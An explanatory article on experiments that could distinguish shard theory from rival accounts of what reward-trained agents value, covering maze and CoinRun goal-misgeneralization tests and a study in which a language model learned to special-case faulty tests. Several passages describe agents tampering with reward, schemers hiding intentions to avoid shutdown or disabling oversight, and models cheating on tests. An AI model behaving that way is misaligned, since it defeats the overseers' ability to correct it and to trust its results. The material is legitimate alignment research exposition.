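# Experiments that could tell shard theory apart from rival accounts of what trained agents value

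## What shard theory claims about trained agents, and what its rivals claim

Shard theory is a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend. The theory's main claim is that training an agent by reward leaves it with many values, each of which steers its behaviour in some situations and is inactive in others. The topic page on shard theory at the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish, defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks".

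Other researchers expect the same kind of training to produce an agent that pursues the reward itself, or one that pursues a single goal in every context. Some accept that trained agents have many context-dependent tendencies but think the idea was already present in machine learning. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, described the choice as between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Which account is right matters for safety because agents with quite different values can behave identically during training and then diverge.

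### Reinforcement learning in a maze

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and a training algorithm changes the agent so that it tends to get higher scores. For example, an agent might get a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trains agents on nearly the same task, with coloured shapes instead of cheese, and this example uses its settings. The maze is an eight-by-eight grid, and the agent moves one square at a time. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of +1 and ends the attempt, or episode. Every other move gives −0.1, and the episode also ends after 200 moves. An agent that reaches the cheese in five moves gets a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and one that never reaches it gets −20.

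The agent's policy is its rule for choosing moves. Here it is a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and gives out a probability for each of the four directions. The network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out random, so the agent wanders and now and then bumps into the cheese. A policy-gradient algorithm then changes the weights after the fact, by a rule whose simplest form is

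$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the move the agent made, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gave to that move. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes the move more probable. The advantage $A$ measures how much better things went after the move than they go on average from that situation, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose the network gives left and right a probability of 50 percent each at a fork, and the agent goes right and finds cheese. If $\alpha A$ equals 1 and the update acts directly on the scores that determine the probabilities, the score for right rises by 0.5, the score for left falls by 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to 73 percent.

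Reward appears in this rule only inside $A$, as a multiplier on a change to the weights, and the network does not receive it as an input. Much of the argument over what trained agents value starts from that fact. In Brown and Young's mazes, for example, the input is a 128-by-128-pixel image.

Training repeats the update over many moves. Brown and Young run three million per training stage, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. Researchers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each one. A situation unlike any of these is out of distribution.

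Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent acts competently out of distribution but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. For instance, if the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze, the agent might learn to go to that corner and later walk past cheese placed elsewhere.

### How a shard forms

Suppose the untrained agent is beside the cheese and happens to step onto it. Some computation in the network responded to the yellow patch next to the agent and made a step towards it more likely. The reward sets off an update that strengthens this computation, so the agent is more likely to take that step the next time it is beside a yellow patch. From then on the agent collects reward whenever it drifts close, so a computation that turns it down a corridor with cheese at the far end begins to lead to reward too. Learning thus works backwards from the reward.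 *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a sympathetic but critical breakdown of the programme, compares the result to a tree. The trunk is the action that brings reward directly, the branches are actions that lead to that action from further away, and the computations of one tree make up one shard.

Context matters because what a network does depends on its input. Weights that detect a yellow patch have little effect on a picture without one, so the reward for cheese mostly doesn't change the agent's behavior elsewhere. A new picture that resembles those seen in training will trigger the same computation, whether or not any reward follows.

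Usually more than one computation precedes a reward. With cheese always in the upper right corner, one part of the network may have responded to the cheese on each successful run and another part to the corner, and the update strengthens both. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how such computations might share control: each adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and the network turns the totals into probabilities. In symbols,

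$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i z_i(s,a)\Big)$$

where $z_i(s,a)$ is the push that shard $i$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and is close to zero in situations that do not activate the shard. Let a corner shard always give 1 point to going right, and let a cheese shard give 2 points to going left when there is cheese on the left. With cheese in view the agent goes left 73 percent of the time (counting only those two moves). Take the cheese away and it goes right 73 percent of the time. Nothing about the agent has changed except which shards are active.

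*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) reaches the same idea from ordinary machine-learning concepts. It distinguishes direct inference, which works out the best action afresh each time, from amortized inference, which stores in the weights a mapping from situations to answers that worked before. Policy-gradient training stores such a mapping, and on this reading shards are just cached behaviours.

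The claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it is not quite right, though. Turner (2022) originally made this claim about policy-gradient methods in *Reward is not the optimization target*, then withdrew it as a general statement that November and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. Shards are also usually defined as consisting of computations that were useful for getting reward, but an update can strengthen a useless move that happened to come shortly before the reward. A trained agent must therefore also contain learned computations that belong to no shard.

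### The theses that experiments on artificial agents can reach

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, condensed shard theory into nine theses in December 2022, and his list is still the usual reference. For example, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, opens with the list before turning to how the theory fares now that language models write out their reasoning. Some of the theses concern human psychology or alignment strategy. Those that matter for experiments on artificial agents can be summarized as four claims.

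Shard theory's basic claim is contextual activation. An agent is well modelled as a set of values, called shards, each of which steers behaviour only in situations like those in which reward reinforced it. Most shards are inactive most of the time.

Shard theory also claims that shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, its internal picture of its surroundings and how they change, and only rarely raw sensations or reward. On this view, the maze agent ends up valuing something to do with cheese, corners or yellow patches. Chan separately lists the corollary that the reward function poorly describes what the agent is trying to bring about.

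Shard theory also claims that training is path dependent, meaning that an agent's final values depend on the order of its training as well as the content. A mild version of this claim is beyond dispute. If a maze contains two cheeses, and the agent always takes the best route it has found so far and assumes the worst about the rest, it will forever return to whichever cheese it finds first. Shard theorists expect a large degree of path dependence from nearly all current training methods, including those that explore much better than this. They have sometimes added that the network's architecture matters comparatively little.

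Shard theory's most ambitious claim is that designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by choosing the reinforcement schedule, meaning which situations are paired with which rewards over the course of training. This does not follow from path dependence. Final values might depend chaotically on the order of training, or depend on the random starting weights, in which case the order would matter but designers still couldn't use it to control the result.

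The lack of an agreed formal definition of a shard weakens all four claims. There is no accepted procedure for listing a trained network's shards or for telling where one ends and the next begins, so experimenters have to test what should follow if shards exist.

### The agent that pursues reward

According to the reward-pursuit account, an agent trained with reward comes to pursue reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that a trained agent keeps acting to maximize the rewards its training led it to expect, even if it receives none after training. For an agent that seriously pursues reward, tampering with the source of the reward is rational because it can yield far more reward than any honest work. Such an agent would also have reason to hide its intentions until humans could no longer shut it down.

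*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may settle on reward rather than cheese because what the reward indicates is ambiguous. People send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. In the maze, "reach the cheese" and "make the reward counter go up" fit every episode equally well.

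Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the main case against this account and, in effect, the founding argument of shard theory. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In a maze, such an agent would choose an empty square that raises its reward counter over cheese that does not. Turner denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents, mainly because reward reinforces computations that the agent was already running. While an agent puts away trash, those computations are about trash, bins and how to grasp things. To become a reward optimizer by the most direct route, the agent would first have to base decisions on reward, so that updates could strengthen that way of deciding. Turner asks why anyone should expect this early in training. Likewise,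 if the trash lies in a blue room, nobody expects the agent to put it away for the sake of the blue walls.

The essay answers two objections. One is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward. In value iteration, for example, the value of a rewarding state spreads back step by step to every state from which the agent can reach it, however remote. Turner answers that the conditions of such theorems fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The other objection is that training selects for agents with high reward. Turner's first answer is that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it, so we can't in general infer that an agent selected for X aims at X. His second answer is more useful to an experimenter. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches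 the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it does not favor agents that aim at reward.

Turner adds that an intelligent agent which already cares about clearing trash would avoid pressing a reward button, because it could foresee that pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and end its interest in clearing trash.

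The essay's claim is narrower than its title. Turner expected generally intelligent agents to acquire some weaker, secondary values around reward, and a note from 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the agent learns a policy directly and does not plan with a separate model of the environment. Turner also conceded that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-directed thinking across many tasks while each task-specific habit gets only narrow support. Chan develops this point into an argument for reward-seeking. Turner left open what happens when training starts from a language model that already has the concept of reward, and later revised part of the argument for that case.

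*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* agrees with Turner's way of reasoning but describes a route to the outcome Turner doubts. A highly competent agent with a strong exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying new things, learns that it is in training, learns that a register somewhere stores its reward, and becomes curious about setting that register high. This requires eight conditions to hold at once, but the essay still considers it plausible. The disagreement is therefore partly an empirical one about whether reward-directed computation ever appears while the weights are still changing, and whether it then gets more reward than competing computations.

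### The agent with one goal

The unified-goal account is compatible with everything Turner says about reward. Its proponents expect training to produce an agent that pursues one goal in all contexts, and that goal may be neither reward nor what the designers intended. They deny shard theory's claim that the agent keeps several distinct values.

The argument starts with a capable agent that builds a world model, predicts the outcomes of possible plans, and carries out the plan with the best outcome. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests that once an agent plans competently for a few outcomes that correlate closely with reward, its older context-bound habits might become irrelevant or get in the way, and further training might remove them. Its behaviour would then depend heavily on the few goals left, so a small change in one of them could change its behaviour a great deal.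 The same essay raises a difficulty with getting this result from a plain policy-gradient method. Each update strengthens particular actions in particular situations, and it is unclear how such updates would improve a general search procedure, or what would determine which outcomes the search aims at.

One participant in the March 2026 discussion takes a position between the two camps. They think shard theory describes current language models fairly well, since these models are not maximizers and do not treat reward as their target. But they think greater intelligence and reflection would by default turn later systems into maximizers that do treat reward as their target.

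Shard theory is partly compatible with this. Another thesis on Chan's list is that the more agentic shards, those that pursue their goals strategically across many contexts, will gain control of the agent. Turner has also sketched a late stage of training in which shards reach a compromise and the agent acts as a coherent maximizer. Finding that a very capable agent pursues a single goal would therefore not by itself refute shard theory. The accounts disagree more sharply about the earlier stages of training, and about whether the final goal still reflects earlier, narrower ones.

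### The same habits under a new name

Another objection is that shard theory is right but adds nothing new. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that a trained network is a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that work on its training data and apply only in some contexts. On the plain-heuristics account, a shard is one or more of these heuristics.

The more sympathetic accounts of shard theory lend some support to the objection that it predicts little that isn't obvious. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* says that cached behaviours follow directly from policy-gradient training. If so, anyone who understood the algorithm should have expected them. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* says that for a pure policy-gradient agent, it is hard to derive predictions from the definition of a shard that are both falsifiable and not obvious. For example, the prediction that actions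 which led to reward become more likely after the next update nearly restates the algorithm. The essay also reports Turner's remark that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

Shard theory has content beyond its definition of a shard. Its stronger claims are that shards are sparsely active and largely independent, that they act through a shared world model by favouring plans with certain predicted results, and that designers can control which ones form. A shard about cheese should find a new route to the cheese when someone moves the walls, unlike a habit of turning right at the second fork, which doesn't involve cheese at all. The plain-heuristics account challenges shard theory only if it also limits how elaborate its "context-dependent habits" may be, because without such limits it can accommodate any result.

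### Several motives behind one training record

In their behavioural selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris instead ask which cognitive patterns (pieces of an agent's computation that drive its behaviour) would act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three prominent answers. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something just before selection in the causal chain, such as reward. Schemers want to survive training because that will give them power to pursue a long-term goal, which could be almost anything. Kludges are mixtures of narrower aims, such as telling users what they like to hear, that happen to score well on the training distribution.

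If a single behaviour scores best, schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges all produce it. They behave differently once the system is deployed. A schemer may try to disable oversight, a fitness-seeker will look for inventive ways to score, and a kludge is unlikely to pursue any unprecedented strategy competently. The post notes that agents commonly cheat on their tasks for higher scores, and that this cheating does not reveal which kind of motive caused it. It also acknowledges that its model leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect and deliberate on their own motives, which might turn out to be the dominant influence on them.

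The agent shard theorists describe looks most like a kludge, which the behavioural selection model allows. Both sides also assume that selecting for reward selects for everything that goes along with reward. Turner uses this premise to show that reward optimizers have no advantage, and in Mallen and Shlegeris's model they have no disadvantage either. A perfect training score is therefore equally good evidence that the maze agent is interested in cheese, in the upper right corner or in the reward counter, as long as the three always occur together.

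## Which predictions differ between the accounts

An experiment can tell two accounts apart only if its outcome is much more likely under one than under the other. A correct prediction is only weak evidence for an account if a rival account predicts the same outcome.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a result $E$ and two accounts $H_1$ and $H_2$, it is the probability of the result if $H_1$ is true, divided by its probability if $H_2$ is true. Bayes' theorem gives the ratio its use:

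$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The odds between the accounts after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

Suppose an experimenter puts the cheese, the corner and a yellow patch in different parts of a maze, and the trained agent makes detours to visit several of them. Suppose also that the probability of such detours is 0.8 under shard theory, 0.7 under the plain-heuristics account and 0.1 under the reward-pursuit account. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has derived any from the accounts. The detours would then favor shard theory over reward pursuit by 8 to 1, but over plain heuristics by only 1.14 to 1. A researcher who started with equal confidence in the three accounts would end with 50 percent on shard theory, 44 percent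 on plain heuristics and 6 percent on reward pursuit.

More experiments of the same kind would do little to distinguish shard theory from plain heuristics. Even if shard theory were true, some would turn out the other way, and each of those would favour plain heuristics by 0.3 to 0.2. On these numbers, it would take about 80 independent experiments, on average, to favour shard theory over plain heuristics by 8 to 1, but only one or two to favour it over reward pursuit by the same ratio. Retraining the agent 80 times from new random weights would not count as 80 independent experiments, because every run would use the same mazes and be subject to the same uncertainty about what each account predicts in them.

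Defenders of a vague account risk little, but they can't claim much credit afterwards. If an account leaves two outcomes equally open, it in effect gives each a probability of 0.5. If a rival gives one of them 0.9, the evidence will favor the rival by only 1.8 to 1 if that outcome occurs, and the vague account by 5 to 1 if the other does.

### Four outcomes to measure

The table gives each account's predictions for four measurable outcomes. "No commitment" means the account is compatible with any result.

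| Outcome | Shard theory | Reward pursuit | Unified goal | Plain heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of proxies pursued once they come apart | Several, each competently | None for its own sake | At most one for its own sake | Several, not always competently |
| Change of preference with context, given the same options | Yes, following the situations in which reward reinforced each value | Only if the context changes which option the agent expects to bring reward | Only if the context changes which option serves the goal | Yes |
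| Effect of training order, given the same content | Large and lasting | Little effect on the final aim | No commitment | No commitment |
| Response to changed beliefs about reward, without further training | Little change | Prompt switch to the new source of reward | No commitment | Little change |

The number of proxies an agent pursues may not show how many things it values. An agent that wants only reward but doesn't know which object brings it may sensibly visit them all, and an agent with one goal may collect several things as means to it. The count can therefore distinguish the accounts only if the agent can tell what now brings reward and loses something by making detours.

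The entry for reward pursuit under training order is inferred from the convergence argument. If training leads to the policy with the most reward, the order of training should not matter. The unified-goal account leaves open whether the agent ends up with the earliest, the simplest or the best rewarded goal. Shard theorists predict that training order has a large effect, but they don't say how large. Brown and Young train their maze agents in successive stages, which makes the size of the effect measurable.

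To test how an agent responds when its beliefs about reward change, the experimenter must be able to change those beliefs. The experimenter can do this with a language model by telling it that the grading has changed, but not with a maze network that sees only a picture. The unified-goal account doesn't give a single prediction for this test, because the response depends on what the agent's goal is. An agent whose one goal is reward would change its behavior to suit the new grading, as would a schemer for as long as it thought training was continuing, but an agent whose one goal is cheese would not.

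The behavioural selection model has no column because it allows several kinds of motive and so leaves all four outcomes open.

Shard theory and the plain-heuristics account make nearly the same predictions. Of the two, only shard theory makes a prediction about training order, and they also differ on how competently the agent will pursue each proxy.

### Whether shard theory predicts anything of its own

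Fabien Roger, an alignment researcher, illustrated the objection with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In his simplified description, one part of the network encodes the position, another chooses moves, and a third, the value function, estimates how good the position is. The first two learn by prediction, and the value function learns from sparse rewards. Shard theory seemed to Roger to describe almost the same design, with a collection of shards in place of the value function. But neural networks often learn context-dependent things, and he expected AlphaGo's value function to be very context-dependent too. He could not see what shard theory predicts beyond the value function being a neural network. He asked whether shards are a way to describe any network in understandable terms or a claim about which kind of network training produces.

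*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* describes a network without shards, which could help identify where the accounts' predictions differ. Such a network could do most of its computation on the input side, comparing the present situation with past rewarded ones, settling on an action and then taking it, instead of adding up the influences of separate shards at the output. It would have no part favouring the cheese that competes with another part favouring the corner. So shard theory can be a claim about the kind of network, and that claim can be false. But both designs could produce the same moves in every maze, in which case we could only tell them apart by looking inside the network. The essay also asks why cached behaviours should split into competing shards at all, and the policy-gradient rule does not settle that question.

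Jacy Reese Anthis raised a related objection after reading several shard theory posts and struggling to see the overall picture. A scientific theory is usually a falsifiable generalization of data that its proponents can state in a paragraph or a diagram. Anthis thought shard researchers were not yet concentrating on falsifiable, non-trivial claims and were mostly developing a language for stating them later. Donald Rubin's potential outcomes and Judea Pearl's causal graphs similarly gave causality researchers a way to state precise theories. Anthis added that replacing "shard" with "value" in one of the founding posts would change its meaning very little.

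Turner conceded that the programme had not reached precise predictions, but offered an informal one. In his example, an agent is trained on mazes in which it starts on the left and the exit, marked in red, is somewhere in the right half. Turner expected it to learn one component that favours going right and another that favours going to red things. It would then go right when no red was in sight, go to red squares when it could see them, and do both competently. This prediction is a real test of shard theory against the view that the agent searches for the exit in every context. Only the competence of the behaviour could separate shard theory from an account based on plain heuristics. Turner took "heuristics" to usually mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, rather than interlocking parts from which intelligence gradually builds up. If defenders of plain heuristics accept that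 description, they might give competent pursuit of both targets a probability of 0.3 where shard theorists give 0.8, and observing it would favour shard theory by about 2.7 to 1. If they allow heuristics to be as elaborate as they like, the ratio falls towards 1.

Turner has also defended shard theory by citing Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory's explanation is that they had been rewarded for deference in similar situations, and it gives no reason to expect unusual deference around chihuahuas. The example shows that shard theory rules something out, but it doesn't distinguish the theory from other accounts on which habits depend on context, because they make the same prediction.

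Shard theory's claims about reinforcement schedules are nearly impossible to test in people, because nobody has a record of what reinforced a given person's behaviour, and one could posit a history that would explain almost any set of values. In artificial agents, the experimenter sets the schedule and can run a different one for comparison.

### The perfect-labels experiment

A 2025 dispute over an experiment shows how hard it is to assign credit when several accounts could have predicted the result. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested whether a model could learn to cheat even if training never rewarded cheating.

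The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write short programs. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by cheating, which meant writing a special exception for the wrong case. The researchers first gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the task) that told it to pass the tests even if that required such an exception. With this prompt, it cheated 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, discarded any remaining cheats, and checked the data by hand. This left 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by an honest program.

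They then trained the model to imitate these examples in two ways. Standard training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating. What they call re-contextualized training removed it, so the model learned to produce the same reasoning and programs without the encouragement. On new problems of the same kind, standard training lowered the rate of cheating, as one would expect from training on honest answers, but re-contextualized training raised it significantly.

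The likely cause is that training on the reasoning in the honest examples taught the model to think about cheating without being asked. In half of those examples the model mentioned the test cases, in 32 percent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 percent it noted that one was wrong. In one example it considered building a workaround for the faulty tests but wrote the correct program instead.

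The researchers also considered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that the text doesn't visibly express. This effect depends largely on both models sharing the same base, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot. In every case, though, re-contextualized training left more cheating than standard training did, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test the proposed cause more directly, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. The experiment covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it.

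Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, although he had withdrawn that idea as a general statement in 2022. He argued that training had reinforced the right choice made for the wrong reasons, and that those reasons had carried over. He said that before 2022 most people had thought of reward as a sieve that lets through only policies with good results, and few had expected an agent's reasons for acting to control how it generalizes. He had wondered whether a model might learn to cheat even with perfect feedback, and had encouraged research in that direction, but he did not claim to have forecast the result in detail.

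Oliver Daniels, commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found the claim of novelty confusing because worries about goal misgeneralization and deceptive AI had always concerned policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, and were widely discussed before 2022. Another commenter replied that in those scenarios the wrong goal helps the agent earn reward, whereas here the model learned thoughts about cheating that earned no reward. A third thought that many people would have given the actual result a reasonable probability if told the set-up, but still gave Turner's way of thinking most of the credit, because coming up with an experiment worth running is usually harder than guessing its result.

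Another objection is that the experiment mainly tests whether a model's written reasoning affects how it generalizes, whereas Turner's older argument depends on the claim that the computation producing that reasoning affects generalization. An update makes the training text more likely through whatever change in the weights is easiest, and that change need not involve the computation that originally produced the text. The model was also trained only to imitate filtered examples, so no reward acted on it directly.

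People disagree about this result mostly because they compared shard theory with different alternatives. Anyone who thought that only the labels on final answers matter would have given a rise in cheating a low probability, perhaps 0.1, so the experiment is strong evidence against that view. But it hardly distinguishes shard theory from plain heuristics, because someone who expected a model to pick up whatever its training text contains would have thought the rise about as likely as Turner did. One commenter gave this kind of explanation, saying that the training made the model's reasoning more concerned with cheating and that models tend to keep their answers consistent with their reasoning.

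A more informative follow-up, suggested in the comments, would continue with ordinary reinforcement learning after the re-contextualized training, always filtering out the cheats, to see whether the habit persists. A lasting habit would favour strong path dependence, while one that faded would suggest that training tends towards the same simple solution regardless of what the model learned earlier.

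### Predictions written before the run

No one in the dispute could cite a probability recorded before the result was known, so no one could calculate a likelihood ratio. Once people know a result, they tend to remember having thought it likely, and every account then seems to have predicted it.

Turner had taken precautions against this in an earlier project. His team studied a maze network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. Team members each recorded forecasts as they worked. Before publishing any results, Turner asked readers for their forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) and promised to release the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

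Informed people disagreed widely in their answers. Among those who gave numbers, the probability that the network had a single objective which it planned for ranged from 0.5 to 80 percent, and the probability that it had several contextually activated goals ranged from 15 to 60 percent. They agreed far more on whether the team would report at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the corner, with forecasts from 60 to 85 percent. The reader who gave 80 percent to a single objective also gave 85 percent to that report, so a finding of two sub-policies would have given this reader little reason to change their mind.

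One of Turner's own forecasts proved correct, which is evidence against pure reward maximization but not against plain heuristics. When rewards count for less the later they arrive, an agent that maximizes reward should care how many steps away the cheese is, not how close it looks in a straight line. Turner expected straight-line distance to matter as well, because cheese that looks close resembles the situations in which the network had earned reward. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) confirmed this in a statistical analysis of thousands of mazes. When the number of steps was equal, the agent was less likely to go for cheese that was further away in a straight line. However, one of the readers had made the same forecast on the ground that this type of network most easily learns to go to cheese when it is nearby. That reader had talked to the team about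 its results, so the forecast was not quite blind, but the reasoning needs only ordinary machine learning.

The team also wrongly expected the agent to choose the cheese less often when the fork in its path was far from the top-right corner, since such a fork is less like the places where it had found cheese in training. With the other factors held constant, the agent chose the cheese more often. The team attributed this to an overly simple statistical model, which may well be right, but the explanation came after the result. A reader of Turner's request had suggested writing down what to expect both if a given assumption holds and if it fails. A wrong forecast then counts against a particular assumption, and the forecaster is less free to blame whichever one matters least to them.

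Having each side state its own probabilities also helps. In a discussion of the maze results, a critic proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment. The original agent had reached the cheese in 69 percent of the test mazes that forced it to choose. The critic offered even odds that a DreamerV3 agent would reach it in more than 90 percent of them. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, and very surprised by more than 99 percent. If "somewhat surprised" means a probability of about 25 percent, a score above 90 percent would favour the critic by only 2 to 1. Turner added that neither outcome would do much to strengthen or weaken shard theory as applied to language models.

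## Choice tests that set learned proxies against each other

In a choice test, the experimenter trains an agent in an environment where several features always accompany the reward, then separates them and observes where the agent goes. The main measurement is how many of these features the agent pursues for their own sake. Shard theory predicts several, while the unified-goal account predicts at most one.

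Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of moves will fail in a new setting. It also requires a proxy that correlates with reward in training but not in the test.

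### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The agent could have earned all of this reward by aiming for the coin, aiming for the wall, or heading right.

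In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. So it had not learned to value coins much. The result is weaker evidence against reward pursuit, because reward had always arrived at the right-hand end in training, and an agent that wanted reward might well have expected to find it there again.

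An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so the researchers measured how often this happens by testing the agent with an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, also found a small advantage of 3.63 percent for a standard agent, but noted that the agent might have gained it just by avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

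Moving right still took the agent to the end wall in these levels, so Langosco and colleagues built others in which it could pass through that wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. They concluded that it had learned to move right and not to reach the wall. The result rules out an agent that wants to stay by the wall. But an agent that also cared a little about reaching the wall would have behaved the same way, because it has to touch the wall to pass through it.

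PPO also trains a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. These estimates help determine the advantage in the update rule. On 950 images from CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent went through it. One training run thus produced two components that responded to different proxies. However, the critic does not choose the agent's moves, so its response to walls is not a shard.

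Small changes to the training levels can change the outcome of the CoinRun test. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure, then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level. With that change, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

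*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why such exceptions matter. If levels where the proxy and the goal diverge are rare, an agent that follows the proxy loses almost no reward on average, so ordinary training barely corrects it. Training agents to minimize their worst expected regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, gives rare levels more weight. In the paper's experiments, this reduced goal misgeneralization without eliminating it. Anyone who runs a choice test therefore has to report exactly how often the proxies diverged in training.

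### Team Shard's prediction

In *Team Shard Status Report*, Udell (2022) announced a plan to test shard theory with CoinRun. Team Shard, a research group that included Quintin Pope, had trained an agent that played the game well. The group planned to put the agent in unfamiliar levels and see whether it valued only coins, a small handful of the proxies that had accompanied them, or all of those proxies. Udell wrote that shard theory mostly predicted that the agent would value all of them, and that an agent that valued only coins would very nearly falsify the theory.

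This was an unusually clear prediction for shard theory, but it depends on the training levels. Agents trained with randomly placed coins learn to go for coins, and shard theory predicts this as readily as its rivals do, because going right doesn't reliably lead to reward in those levels. An agent that valued only coins would count against the theory only if the coin had always been at the right-hand end during training.

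The plan also did not separately cover an agent that values exactly one thing other than coins, such as going right. Langosco and colleagues' results look most like this case, which fits the unified-goal account better than shard theory. And an experimenter could never confirm that an agent valued every proxy that correlates with coins, because no one can list them all.

A reader asked whether the "small handful" referred to the kind of result Langosco and colleagues had already published. The team said it did, and admitted that it had not considered the result enough in its early planning. It had meant to replicate the result and then vary the training conditions to see how the learned values changed.

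Instead, the team switched from CoinRun to text adventures, expecting to learn more from language models. *the shard theory alignment scheme* describes the new set-up, which used reinforcement learning to train the language model GPT-J on Microsoft's TextWorld games. The weaker GPT-2 had played too badly to learn from reward. It invented impossible actions, such as declaring that it had got the gold out of a locked box. One critic replied that toy models would make it much easier to understand what shapes an agent's values. Another proposed publishing predictions of an agent's behaviour and internal circuits before training it in a new toy environment. Turner's group later did something closer to this with the maze-solving network.

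### The detour test

An agent may care about a proxy and still pass it by for something it values more. To detect the weaker value, the experimenter has to make the stronger one harder to satisfy. The team described a way to do this in the discussion under Udell's report. The experimenter places two proxies so that approaching one takes the agent away from the other, then moves one much closer to the agent. If the agent switches to whichever is closer, it must care about both, because it gives something up for each and would never make a detour for a proxy it had no interest in.

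Suppose that in every training maze the cheese was in the upper right corner. In the test mazes, the agent starts at a junction with the cheese down one corridor and the empty corner down the other, and the episode ends when it reaches either. The experimenter varies the distances and runs 100 mazes at each setting. A simple model of the agent's choices is

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k[(v_1 - d_1) - (v_2 - d_2)]}}$$

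where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of the cheese and the corner, measured in steps, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their distances from the agent, and $k$ sets how sharply the agent distinguishes better options from worse ones.

Suppose the agent chooses the cheese in 88 mazes out of 100 when the cheese is two steps further away than the corner, in 50 when it is six steps further, and in 12 when it is ten steps further. The even split at six steps means the agent values the cheese six steps more than the corner. Here $k$ is 0.5, and 100 mazes near the even split would be enough to estimate this difference to within about one step either way.

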